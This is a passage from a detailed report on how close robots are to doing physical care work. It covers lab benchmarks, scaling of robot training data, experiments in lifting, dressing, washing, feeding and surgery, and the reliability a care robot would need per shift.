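| Significant limits in the lab | Single skills work under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting keys and other small objects, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish, watering plants |
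| Validated in the lab | Most of the task works fairly reliably in controlled settings | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting parcels |
| Pilot | Limited use in the real world | Delivering food, moving a person through a building |
| Production | Proven commercial use | Picking items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

Robots can handle varied objects when the surroundings suit them, as in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person for the rare item it can't handle. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time. But Vulcan works where there are no people, and Amazon can arrange the shelves for it.

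Robots were further behind on laundry. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. Dyna Robotics' machines had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, but towels vary little. In the best furniture demonstration, a robot held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

Moving a person through a building is the task that sounds most like nursing. Self-driving wheelchairs already carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, but they don't help passengers into or out of the seat, which is the part that takes up a carer's time.

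Most robots that handle objects were 3 to 10 times slower than people. Epoch AI doesn't consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can work while its owner is out. That reasoning applies to doing a care home's laundry at night, but not to helping a resident who is waiting to get off the toilet.

Since then, robots have improved most at simple tasks. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that GEN-1, a model the company Generalist AI released in April, succeeded 99% of the time on certain tasks, up from about 64% for its predecessor. It needed roughly an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist AI says that GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks". Companies such as Figure have moved tidying robots from the laboratory into home trials, where the robots often fail.

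Robots have hardly improved at food preparation and assembly, at least in independent tests. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave ten robot models ten attempts at each of 18 tasks. In 100 attempts per task, the models never made the bread or plugged in a charger, and they succeeded once at preparing other food and once at taking LEGO apart.

### A hundred homes, and a new one

The best-known transfer experiment used Physical Intelligence's π0.5, an earlier model related to π0.7. The company trained it on data from about 104 homes, then had it tidy homes that were not in its training data. The company also trained a comparison version in the test homes. According to Epoch AI, the original version did nearly as well as the comparison version, though it often failed on the first try.

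If a robot does as well in an unfamiliar bedroom as in one where it has practised, most of its remaining failures come from a lack of skill rather than from the unfamiliar room. That is encouraging for bed-making and clearing tables in care homes, where rooms differ from each other less than private homes do.

Epoch AI points out that a robot may cope more easily with a new place than with a familiar object in a new state, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it. Researchers had not tested such changes. Success in new places is therefore weaker evidence that robots could handle patients, whose state can change within hours. An arm that bent easily in the morning may be stiff by evening.

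To test whether broad training helps, the Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with specialists that had each learned only one task, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. After extra practice on the tasks, the broadly trained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all of them. This is good evidence that experience with other jobs does no harm and often helps. But both kinds of model had practised the task in question, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot can do a job it has never practised.

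Skills may also have to carry over from one robot to another, since a care home's robot is unlikely to have the same hands as the one in the laboratory. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (February 2026) describes a model that adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of unstructured practice data. But washing and dressing involve a lot of contact, and Pei found little evidence so far that such skills carry over between hands of different shapes without retraining.

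### Blind tests at 124 sites

Companies usually choose the tasks in their own demonstrations. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had operators choose them instead. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the operators tested eight AI models at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. An operator made up a task from whatever objects were nearby, and two models attempted it one after the other on the same robot. The operator didn't know which model was which, and neither model had practised the task.

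After 5,699 of these comparisons, no model had succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of six categories, such as stacking, opening things and handling cloth. Operators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The models completed 31% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, but 0.4% of attempts at those rated 9 or 10.

The results were very different after training on the tasks. In a separate part of the study, five specialised robot models each received 100 demonstrations of every task, recorded where the test would take place, and then made 25 attempts per task.

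| Robot | Best model's average success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Cheap single arm | 82% |
| Research-grade single arm | 84% |
| Pair of arms | 94% |
| Walking humanoid | 0% |

Some of the improvement may be due to easier tasks, since the operators in the other part could ask for anything they thought feasible. But the gap between about 10% and about 90% is so large that on-the-spot practice must explain much of it. Practice may not always work, however. On the humanoid, five models made 625 attempts at jobs such as folding a towel and loading a washing machine, and none succeeded.

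For care, safety problems matter as much as the averages. Evaluators stopped testing one model after a single attempt at opening a drawer, and another after nine attempts at using a microwave, because continuing was unsafe. Each model had just learned from 100 demonstrations of its task.

Three of the eight models in the untrained test were general-purpose AI systems: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In 901 direct comparisons with specialised robot models, Astra and Opus completed on average 11 to 12 percentage points more of the task, while Grok completed 7.5 points less. This supports Ajeya Cotra's view that better general AI can make existing robots more useful, although robots that get further through a task often still don't finish it.

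The ten-model test by Chen and colleagues supports Cotra more directly. The best model, again π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of 180 attempts. Expert operators, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice, completed every task by controlling the same robots remotely. The arms and grippers were therefore capable of this work under highly skilled control, but the software was not good enough.

The same π0.5 averaged a 94% success rate on the pair of arms in Nguyen and colleagues' study. It had trained on the tasks in both studies, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks and the way the researchers trained it. A robot's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it was doing. Both studies left out the newest company models, such as π0.7 and Dyna's DYNA-2, so the best robots of late 2026 may be better than these results suggest.

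### Small changes that stop a robot

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models in simulation on the same tasks in a standard scene and in scenes with different backgrounds, lighting and target objects, and up to 25 irrelevant objects on the table. Scores were out of 100 and gave credit for partly finished tasks. In the changed scenes, π0.5's score fell from 20.9 to 5.8, and the score of the model that did best in the standard scene fell from 22.0 to 1.6. All but one of the models lost at least 64% of their score, and the exception had scored almost nothing in the standard scene.

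*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that in earlier benchmarks, a new camera angle or a different starting position usually hurt robots' performance more than new lighting or a new background. A care robot would face these harder changes all the time, because it would see the bed from a slightly different angle on every visit and the patient would never be lying in quite the same position.

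### The 100,000-year data gap

Optimists expect more data to solve these problems, as it did for language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that enough will be available soon. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) compares robots with models that learned from the internet. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model, Goldberg explains in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

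The figure is easy to reproduce. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Suppose a model trains on 20 trillion tokens and the reader never sleeps:

20 trillion ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 ÷ 525,600 minutes a year ≈ 98,000 years

Sawtell-Rickson started with much less text and estimated 20,000 years. The abstract of an NYU talk by Goldberg counts images as well as words. The number could therefore be off by a factor of several, but any reasonable estimate is enormous.

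Robots may not have to wait that long. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, and the time needed to record them depends on how many people or robots record at once.

| Source of data | Hours recorded | Time to reach 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, for its first model | 10,000 a year | 87,600 years |
| Generalist AI in November 2025 | 10,000 a week | About 1,700 years |
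| 12,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 88 million a year | 10 years |
| 90,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 657 million a year | 16 months |

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, by itcanthink, gives the Physical Intelligence figure and argues, in reply to Goldberg, that larger fleets and simulation could speed up data collection. Bank of America expected companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026. If they all did varied and useful work, they would close the gap before the end of the decade, but few of them can do such work at present.

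Reading time is also an odd way to estimate how much data a robot needs. A person awake for 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 hours of experience by age 18, and can then learn within days to wash a patient. Generalist AI had half a million hours of recordings by April 2026, nearly five times as much, but its robots are less capable than an 18-year-old. People learn far more from each hour, perhaps because they can feel what they touch and choose what to try next.

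### Video, simulation and working robots

Goldberg doubts that videos of people can fill the gap, because a flat picture doesn't show the exact movements of the hands. The strongest counterexample is Dyna Robotics' model DYNA-2, which learned from the company's million hours of first-person video. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company tested the model on 39 tasks before giving it any robot data, and every score improved as the amount of video grew.

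The kind of recording used to train a robot matters a great deal. Pei describes a project in which 10,000 hours of data from sensor gloves were more useful than 2 million hours of web video, after identical further training. The Robot Report writes that Generalist AI's foundation models also learn from cheap devices that people wear while they work. Five full-time carers wearing sensor gloves would record 10,000 hours in a year.

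Goldberg says simulation works well for running and acrobatics but has not worked for useful handwork. Simulated scores can also mislead. On RLBench, a set of short simulated tasks, the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. On longer household tasks, the best success rate was only 12%. The report's highlights call these "real household tasks", but these were also simulated.

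Goldberg proposes that engineers use conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell. The robot would then learn from data it collects every day at work, as Waymo's cars do. Machines made by Ambi Robotics, where Goldberg also works, have sorted more than 100 million packages.

That route produces data mainly about jobs that robots can already do. Robots can learn a great deal about packages by handling a hundred million of them, but Moxi learns little about patients from making deliveries. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the quality and variety of the company's data matter more than the amount. A robot that makes beds and carries trays could learn about bedrooms, but somebody would still have to find a safe way for it to start touching the people in them.

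### Does error fall predictably with more data?

Language models improved so steadily with more data that companies could forecast the gains before paying for them. Generalist AI says the same now holds for robots. It trained copies of a model on different amounts of general data, gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how badly each predicted the next movement in recordings it had not seen. The error followed a simple rule:

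L(D) = (C ÷ D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of general data, and C and α are constants the company fitted to its results for each set of tasks. A larger α means extra data helps more. Blind tests on real robots showed the same trend. The rule held only for big enough models, and those with a billion parameters soon stopped improving.

A small improvement in how well a model predicts movements can evidently prevent many failed attempts at tasks. For DYNA-2, gmagazine gives an α of 0.018, so ten times as much video cuts the prediction error by only about 4%. As the video increased from 1,000 hours to a million, the error fell by 12%, but the overall score on a separate set of 14 tasks, after some robot training, rose from 20% to 53%.

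The score rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53% with each tenfold increase in video, an average gain of 11 points. If that trend continued, closing Goldberg's gap of 876 million hours with video would bring the score to about 85%, and reaching 95% would take more than 6 billion hours. Extrapolating from four points is unreliable, but it suggests that making a robot dependable with video alone would take a very large amount of it.

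Training robots on the task itself seems to take less effort. Generalist AI's highest success rates, up to 99%, came from models trained on both general data and more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks.

Averages can also hide sudden jumps on individual tasks. DYNA-2 never turned the key of a lockbox after 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time after a million, according to topicqueue. The same could happen with dressing or feeding, so a success rate of zero today is weak evidence that a skill is decades away, though it is no evidence that the skill is close either.

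Independent researchers are less convinced that robots follow scaling laws. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law like those in language and vision, largely because physical data costs so much. Generalist AI and Dyna measured their scaling laws on private data and tasks they chose, and both want investors to believe that more money will buy better robots. The trends are probably real for the tasks they tested, but no company has published a scaling curve for any care task, so it is unknown whether the trends hold for touching people.

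### What ten times more data per step would mean for care

One way to apply Holson's tenfold rule to care is to take Nguyen and colleagues' 100 demonstrations per task as the number needed for a robot that works in one place with one set of objects. Suppose each demonstration takes two minutes and the robot has to learn all 33 tasks on the US list for nursing assistants.

| What the robot must cope with | Demonstrations per task | Hours for 33 tasks |
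|---|---|---|
| One room and one set of objects | 100 | 110 |
| New rooms | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| New clothes and equipment as well | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| New patients as well | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Patients who resist or suddenly move | 1,000,000 | 1.1 million |

Even the data in the last row would take only about two years to record at Generalist AI's 2025 pace, or one year's work for 550 carers. On these assumptions, the amount of data needed would not keep robots out of care for decades. But the result depends heavily on the factor of ten. If each step multiplied the data needed by 30 instead, the last row would be 89 million hours.

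The experiment in 104 homes is a rough check on the second row. Increasing the number of homes tenfold twice, from one to about a hundred, mostly solved a single kind of change. Holson may therefore be too optimistic, unless the company needed much less data from each home.

However, a robot may not have to repeat every stage of training for each new task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that attempted ten tasks that were new to it, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. It succeeded 59% of the time after seeing one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% of the time with five minutes of data per task. If general training can cover new rooms, clothes and equipment once for all tasks, the table greatly overstates the work required.

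The company calls these tasks simple and short, and compares the result to GPT-3. If GEN-1.5 is a better match for GPT-3 than RT-2 was, Lee's comparison would point to 2031 instead of 2028.

None of these experiments involved handling a person. The results with rooms, bedding and trays are directly relevant to the fetching and tidying around care, and those with cloth are partly relevant to dressing patients. For lifting and washing patients, the experiments mainly show that a robot could find the bed, basin and towel.

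A care home could partly avoid the need for skills to carry over by training a robot on its own residents, as Nguyen and colleagues did with drawers and towels. An operator who dressed and undressed one resident by remote control once a day would record 100 demonstrations of each task in a little over three months. By then the resident's arm might be stiffer, or a new resident might have moved in, and the robot would again face conditions it had not been trained on.

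## What robots have done so far in hands-on care

The experiments with towels, drawers and T-shirts provide little evidence about touching people, but other researchers have been testing robots on human bodies for more than fifteen years. Their robots range from one that lifted a very light mannequin in a laboratory to machines that draw blood in hospitals.

### Lifting and turning

RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, began building robots to lift people in about 2008. It gave them rounded bear faces to make patients less wary, according to APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. In 2011 Guinness World Records recognised one of them, RIBA-II, as the first prototype robot able to lift a patient from a bed or wheelchair. In 2015 RIKEN followed it with ROBEAR, which weighed 140 kilograms, about 90 kilograms less than RIBA-II. These robots were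 strong enough to lift a real adult, but a carer stood beside RIBA and steered it by touching its arms, and RIKEN never turned ROBEAR into a product.

AIREC, a humanoid on a wheeled base from Waseda University in Tokyo, is a more recent attempt to move patients without a carer. In a laboratory demonstration, it slid its arms behind a mannequin on a care bed, lifted it, turned and set it down in a wheelchair without help. AIREC had learned the movements in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many variations and keeps those that score well. The real robot then replayed them "open loop", meaning that it did not correct its movements as it went, so it would presumably have carried on if the mannequin had slipped.

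The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms, and the researchers had loosely fastened its wrists and knees to make it easier to handle. Its whole weight was

15 × 9.8 ≈ 147 newtons

That is about the force a carer in Jordan and colleagues' laboratory used just to raise a cooperative patient's trunk. APPSO reports that AIREC's shoulders are too weak to lift a person weighing more than about 50 kilograms, so it could not lift most adults even with perfect software. Strength is probably the easier problem, since RIBA-II was strong enough 15 years ago.

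In February 2025, AIREC put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side without lifting him, according to Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025). Carers use this movement to prevent bedsores and to change pads. Toileting and changing pads took enrolled nurses in Singapore about an hour of each day shift, so a robot that could do all of this work would be very useful. To change a pad, though, the robot would also have to remove the soiled pad, clean the skin and fit a new pad while the person stayed on their side.

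At a care-robot contest in a Beijing retirement community, a two-armed Chinese prototype leaned forward, put its arms around an adult sitting on a mock care bed, slowly lifted them, turned and lowered them into a chair. *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活* (2026), a report in the Beijing daily newspaper 北京日报, described the contest in August 2026, shortly after its final. The founder of the company behind the robot said that its maximum load was 90 kilograms and that the company had previously tested it only in laboratories.

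The newspaper doesn't mention whether somebody was operating the robot, how many people it lifted or how long each lift took. The person was also sitting up and apparently cooperating, and someone who is limp or afraid is much harder to lift. AIREC worked without an operator, but on a light mannequin. The Beijing robot carried an adult, possibly with an operator's help. A robot that carried adults of different weights without an operator, dozens of times, would be a real advance on either.

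The lifting robots already used in care homes are simpler. A carer has to fetch a machine like Hug, position the resident and work the controls. James Wright watched carers in Japan reject Hug.

### Japan's targets for care robots

AIREC belongs to a government-funded programme with unusually specific goals. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, sets them out as levels of autonomy in the presentation *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*.

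| Target date | What a single robot should do |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Several kinds of housework and medical work, with routine interaction with people |
| 2030 | Simple housework, nursing care and medical treatment involving physical contact, in cooperation with people |
| 2040 | Many tasks involving physical contact, semi-autonomously, including minimally invasive care and treatment |
| After 2050 | Many tasks involving physical contact, fully autonomously, including invasive procedures |

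The goals for 2030 include bed baths, help with walking and ultrasound scans, with tests in nursing homes, hospitals and private homes. Sugano expects AIREC to be ready for care and medical facilities around 2030 and to cost at least 10 million yen ($67,000), according to Tuoi Tre News (2025). A robot at that price would cost roughly $5 to $19 an hour if it ran day and night, by the formula used earlier for repair costs. That is less than the $30 an hour Binder uses for a human worker, so the price would not rule out using it.

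The robot planned for 2030 is still supposed to work alongside people, so 2030 is not a target date for human-level care. Waseda University lists moving patients, cleaning their bodies, feeding them and replacing intravenous drips among its aims for 2050. A robot that did a carer's physical tasks without help would fall somewhere between the 2040 and 2050 goals. That is about the same as, or later than, the Metaculus median of 2041 for a nappy-changing robot.

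These are also goals rather than forecasts, and research programmes tend to set goals that assume things go well. With four years left until the 2030 date, AIREC can lift 15 kilograms. A bed bath needs much less strength than lifting, so that goal could be closer.

### Dressing

Dressing experiments have involved many more attempts than lifting experiments, though most have covered only part of the task. In *Learning Garment Manipulation Policies Toward Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2022), Fan Zhang and Yiannis Demiris of Imperial College London used a two-armed robot and a medical training mannequin. The robot took a hospital gown from a rail, unfolded it, lifted the mannequin's arms in turn and put the gown on. It succeeded in about 90% of 200 attempts. The experiment covered nearly the whole task, but a mannequin's arms never stiffen, and a gown that opens at the back is about the easiest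 garment to put on someone else.

Yufei Wang and colleagues tested a dressing robot on 17 volunteers in *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023). They made 510 attempts, with the volunteers' arms in different positions. The robot started with the garment in its gripper and pulled one sleeve up one arm. On average it covered 86% of the arm's length. On an arm 60 centimetres long, that would leave about 8 centimetres below the shoulder for a carer to cover.

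The volunteers in that study had to keep still. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, the 2025 study in which people were asked whether the force felt appropriate, 12 people moved their arms while a robot dressed them in long-sleeved clothes, over 264 attempts. The robot combined camera images with force measurements and did much better than earlier methods.

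This is progress on one difficulty of care. But someone who scratches their head halfway through a sleeve is still much easier to dress than someone with paratonia, whose muscles tighten because the robot is moving their arm. A natural next experiment would be to dress people with stiff limbs and measure whether the robot slows down when it should.

### Washing

In 2010 researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot called Cody wipe an able-bodied person's arm and leg. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) described a robot arm that washed, rinsed and dried people's skin. The arm used an ordinary camera and a thermal camera to tell dry, soapy and wet areas apart, and held a soft tool designed to press gently. Twelve people, one with severe mobility limitations, tried it and generally found it comfortable.

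A full bed bath also includes the back, the groin and folds of skin. Carers have to turn the person and hold limbs out of the way to reach these, so a robot would need to combine washing with the lifting and turning that AIREC is only beginning to do. In 2017, 3% of Japanese nursing homes had "bathing robots", but that category mainly covers equipment that helps people in and out of the bath.

Some companies already advertise much more. Zuowei Technology in Shenzhen has two humanoids, Tianshu and Tianji, designed for disabled older people. APPSO lists help with washing, dressing, feeding, toileting, walking and transfers among their functions. Without test results that give the number of people, attempts and failures for each task, it is impossible to say whether these robots are ahead of the research machines or behind them.

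### Feeding

Feeding is the task researchers have tested most thoroughly with disabled people. It also took up more of carers' time than any other kind of direct care in the two Japanese homes Kato and colleagues studied.

Simple feeding machines have been on sale for more than twenty years. They scoop food from a fixed dish and bring it to a fixed point in front of the person, who leans forward to take it. Many people with severe disabilities can't lean forward, so the spoon has to go into the mouth. *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm built to do this. The arm tracks the mouth with cameras, even when the spoon blocks part of the view, and uses force measurements to tell a bite from a muscle spasm or a push of the tongue, so that it can give way or hold steady as needed. It fed 13 people with a range of mobility problems.

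That test was more demanding than any of the dressing studies because the robot had to interpret forces from the bodies of people who need help. It also partly addresses the worry that a robot can't tell a caught sleeve from a tightened muscle, since the robot made a similar distinction in the mouth, although a spoon is much simpler than a sleeve.

Researchers at the University of Washington have tested a feeding robot outside the laboratory. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-Assisted Feeding System for Out-of-Lab Use* (2025), Nanavati and colleagues had six people with motor impairments use it to eat meals in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The robot picked up the main dishes about 80% of the time. One of the six then used it at home for five days and ate ten meals. The default settings caused trouble when he ate in bed in dim light or worked during a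 meal, but he could adjust the system himself and finished every meal.

An 80% success rate is tolerable here because a missed piece of broccoli wastes only a few seconds, but it would be disastrous for lifting. The participants could also choose each bite and tell the robot when to continue, and some valued that control. Many nursing-home residents could not do this. A resident with dementia may forget to swallow, turn away or need coaxing, and a carer has to notice signs of choking. The studies are good evidence that robots can feed alert people who can't use their arms, but much weaker evidence that they can feed the residents who account for most of the mealtime work in care homes.

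### Drawing blood and checking vital signs

MagicNurse, a Chinese robot, had drawn blood from volunteers more than 3,000 times by 2021. *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration*, a review by Wang, Chen and Xiao (2024), reports that the machine has a success rate of 94.3% and that patients found it less painful and preferred it.

The review also lists an automated device with a success rate of 87% for people with difficult veins and 97% for others. If that were right, difficult veins would hardly be a problem for machines. But the same two percentages appear in *First-in-Human Evaluation of a Hand-Held Automated Venipuncture Device* (Leipheimer, Balter and colleagues, 2019), where 87% is the rate for all 31 participants and 97% is the rate for the 25 whose veins were easy to reach. The review seems to have mislabelled the lower figure. The rate for the other six people would then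 be roughly

(0.87 × 31 − 0.97 × 25) ÷ 6 ≈ 45%

Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the very sick patients who need the most blood tests often have poor veins, so 45% may be closer than 97% to what a hospital would see in its hardest cases. In that trial, a person held the device against the arm while the machine used ultrasound to aim the needle. The whole procedure took about a minute and a half.

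A robot that can draw blood can't necessarily insert a cannula. To draw blood, the needle only has to stay in the vein long enough to fill a tube. A cannula has to slide along the inside of the vein and remain there after the needle comes out, and somebody has to fix it to the skin.

Some other checks don't require touch. Wang and colleagues describe Dr. Spot, a robot with infrared and ordinary cameras that can help staff detect abnormal vital signs from a distance within ten seconds. Trained staff have to operate it, and blood pressure usually still needs a cuff. However, during night shifts, enrolled nurses in Singapore spent much longer on vital signs than on bathing patients, so measuring vital signs without contact could save some nurses more time than a robot that bathed patients perfectly.

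### Surgery, with and without a surgeon in control

Surgical experiments show how well robots can handle soft, wet tissue, although nurses don't perform surgery themselves. In some experiments, software controls the instruments, and in others, a surgeon controls a humanoid robot that holds them. The two kinds of result often appear side by side in the news.

The best-known autonomous result comes from Johns Hopkins University, where a surgical robot operated successfully on all eight gallbladders it was tested on, outside a living body and without human intervention (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SRT-H*). One part of the software chose the next step in words, including corrections after mistakes, and another part turned the words into movements. The robot had learned from videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, with captions describing each task, according to The Robot Report. Fierce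 Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reports that it recovered by itself when it first put an instrument in the wrong place. It was slower than a human surgeon, but Electronics360 describes the results as comparable.

Fierce Biotech calls these eight gallbladder removals, but *SRT-H* claims autonomy only for steps within an operation. The 17 tasks involved finding the right duct and artery, putting clips on them and cutting them. Eight successes in a row also leave a lot of uncertainty about how often the robot would fail. A robot that failed in one case out of five would still have about a 17% chance of getting through eight without a failure:

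0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, had two robot arms remove the appendix from live rabbits, whose tissue bleeds and moves with each breath. To collect training data without a robot, they fixed small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 examples on four live rabbits. The trained robot then completed the operation in three of four other rabbits. The surgeon had to indicate when to move on to each phase, because the software meant to recognise the phases did not work properly with the camera used in the live operations.

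Yee and colleagues also first trained the model on recordings from dead rabbits, and found that this made no difference to its decisions in live ones. This weakens the case for training care robots mainly on mannequins, although one experiment on rabbit appendixes can't settle the matter. Their recording method is more encouraging. If a robot can learn to operate from sensors on a surgeon's own instruments, it might also be possible for one to learn to dress people from sensors on a carer's gloves.

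*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that an experienced surgeon removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by remotely controlling a Unitree G1, a fairly cheap humanoid robot.

| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Time the surgeon spent controlling the robot | 56 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Times the team positioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
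| Pauses of more than three minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Complications | No major ones | Minor bile leak and bleeding |

The surgical team placed the clips by hand because no suitable tool would fit the robot, and a human assistant held the camera most of the time. The team also put the robot in a safety harness. In a separate test, 13 surgeons moved pegs around a training board. They averaged 118 seconds with da Vinci, the leading purpose-built surgical robot, compared with 560 seconds with the humanoid and 878 seconds with hand-held instruments. They made about six errors on average with the humanoid and one with da Vinci.

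The pig operations show that a general-purpose humanoid's arms can do delicate work when a surgeon supplies the judgement, which supports Ajeya Cotra's view that software is further behind than hardware. They don't show that a humanoid can operate by itself. The same applies to the humanoid that held an endoscope during an operation on a human cadaver. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) says that the operator met the cognitive demands of the task "for now".

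A third humanoid, shown by Samsung Medical Center in Seoul in September 2026, did work closer to a theatre nurse's. It passed instruments to a surgeon on spoken request, and also cut and stitched gallbladder tissue. In laboratory tests it recognised things correctly and completed its movements more than 95% of the time, according to 서울신문's *도구 나르고 담낭 가르고… 로봇, 세계 최초로 의사와 협업 수술* (2026), a Korean newspaper report. 진 (2026), in *수술실부터 재활병동까지…의료현장 파고드는 K-로봇*, notes that the demonstration was not performed on a person or a live animal.

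### Humanoids on wards and in care homes

Several hospitals and care homes tried humanoids in 2026, but the jobs they gave them hardly involved touching patients.

Hallym University Sacred Heart Hospital in South Korea is developing a humanoid robot with the company Blue Robin. In November the hospital ran a basic test of whether an early model could get around a mock ward in its simulation centre. The robot drove through narrow gaps and handed over gowns and medical supplies, according to 이데일리's *한림대성심병원, 휴머노이드 로봇 병원 업무 기초 테스트* (2026), a Korean news report.

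Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre robot at an Italian hospital, can fetch water for patients, show them the way to their treatment and take the place of a doctor who is somewhere else, according to AFP's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). These jobs put it in the same room as patients, where the Hallym robot has not yet worked, but none requires moving or holding a patient's body.

Since July, Donut Robotics and Charm Care, which runs more than 100 care homes, have been testing a full-sized, two-legged humanoid robot called cinnamon in one of those homes in Japan. Charm Care is also investing 300 million yen in Donut Robotics. APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a press release from Donut Robotics, reports that the robot can already patrol the building and that residents have responded well to it. The next goal is for it to answer nurse calls by going to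 the resident and helping with the request.

How useful that would be depends on what residents ask for. A robot could bring a blanket or pass on a message, but a resident who needed the toilet would still have to wait for a carer. Cinnamon is also about 170 centimetres tall and walks on two legs, and Brooks advises people to keep well away from robots of that kind.

Other developers are deliberately avoiding physical care. At a Japanese exhibition in October, the presenter of a laundry-handling robot said it was meant to take over work that care staff don't have to do themselves, according to 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*. A Korean hospital humanoid announced in September is meant to carry medicines and guide visitors, according to 구 (2026), in *의약품 나르고 안내까지 척척” 병원 누비는 ‘K-휴머노이드’ 개발*. Starting with such tasks is a sensible way to get robots into care homes early, but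 like Moxi's deliveries, it would produce little data about handling people.

### How far each task has got

The table uses the four events defined at the start: first demonstration, reliable performance in unfamiliar settings, approved and affordable use, and replacement of workers.

| Task | Best evidence | Furthest event |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting from bed to chair | AIREC with a 15-kilogram mannequin and no operator; Beijing prototype with an adult | First demonstration. Machines that a carer operates are already in use |
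| Turning in bed | AIREC with a researcher | First demonstration |
| Dressing | Robot arms with 29 volunteers in two studies, one sleeve at a time | First demonstration, repeated many times |
| Washing | Robot arm with 12 people, one severely disabled | First demonstration |
| Feeding | Robot arms with about 19 disabled people, including ten meals in one home | Simple devices are in use. Placing food in the mouth is at first demonstration |
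| Drawing blood | Specialised machines with thousands of volunteers | In use at some hospitals |
| Steps in an operation | Surgical robot on eight specimens; robot arms in four live rabbits | First demonstration |

No task has clearly reached the fourth event. Feeding and blood-drawing machines also reached the third event without fully passing the second, since they work only in arranged conditions. The person has to lean towards the spoon or keep an arm still on a support, and staff take over for anyone who can't. Hospitals can evidently find a machine worth using long before it works for every patient.

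Specialised machines are therefore well ahead of humanoids in use. Robot arms built for one task also lead in dressing, washing and feeding, and the autonomous surgical results came from purpose-built or fixed arms. The humanoid AIREC is ahead only in lifting and turning without an operator, where all results are still early. Pei reviewed research on robot hands up to November 2026 and found little evidence about long-term reliability, even for handling objects.

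The success of specialised machines is only weak evidence that a general-purpose care robot is close, because much of that success comes from simplifying each task. A care home could buy separate machines for meals, dressing and washing, but someone would still have to fetch each one, set it up and move the resident between them.

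## How reliable and safe a care robot must be, and how long approval takes

The reliability a care robot needs depends on how often it acts and what happens when it fails. Robotics papers usually report the share of attempts that succeed, but a ward manager would want to know how often something will go wrong during a shift.

### From success rates to shifts

Suppose a robot touches or moves people 100 times in a shift, and each action succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a shift without a failure is then p¹⁰⁰.

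| Success rate per action | Chance of a shift without failure | Average failures in 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.2% | 600 |
| 99% | 37% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1 |

The first row is the best average Nguyen and colleagues measured for a pair of robot arms handling objects rather than people. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would still fail at least once in most shifts.

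A company would also have to prove that its robot is this good. Suppose it wants to show that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 actions, and it tests the robot n times without a single failure. For 95% confidence, a robot that really failed once in 10,000 must have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test:

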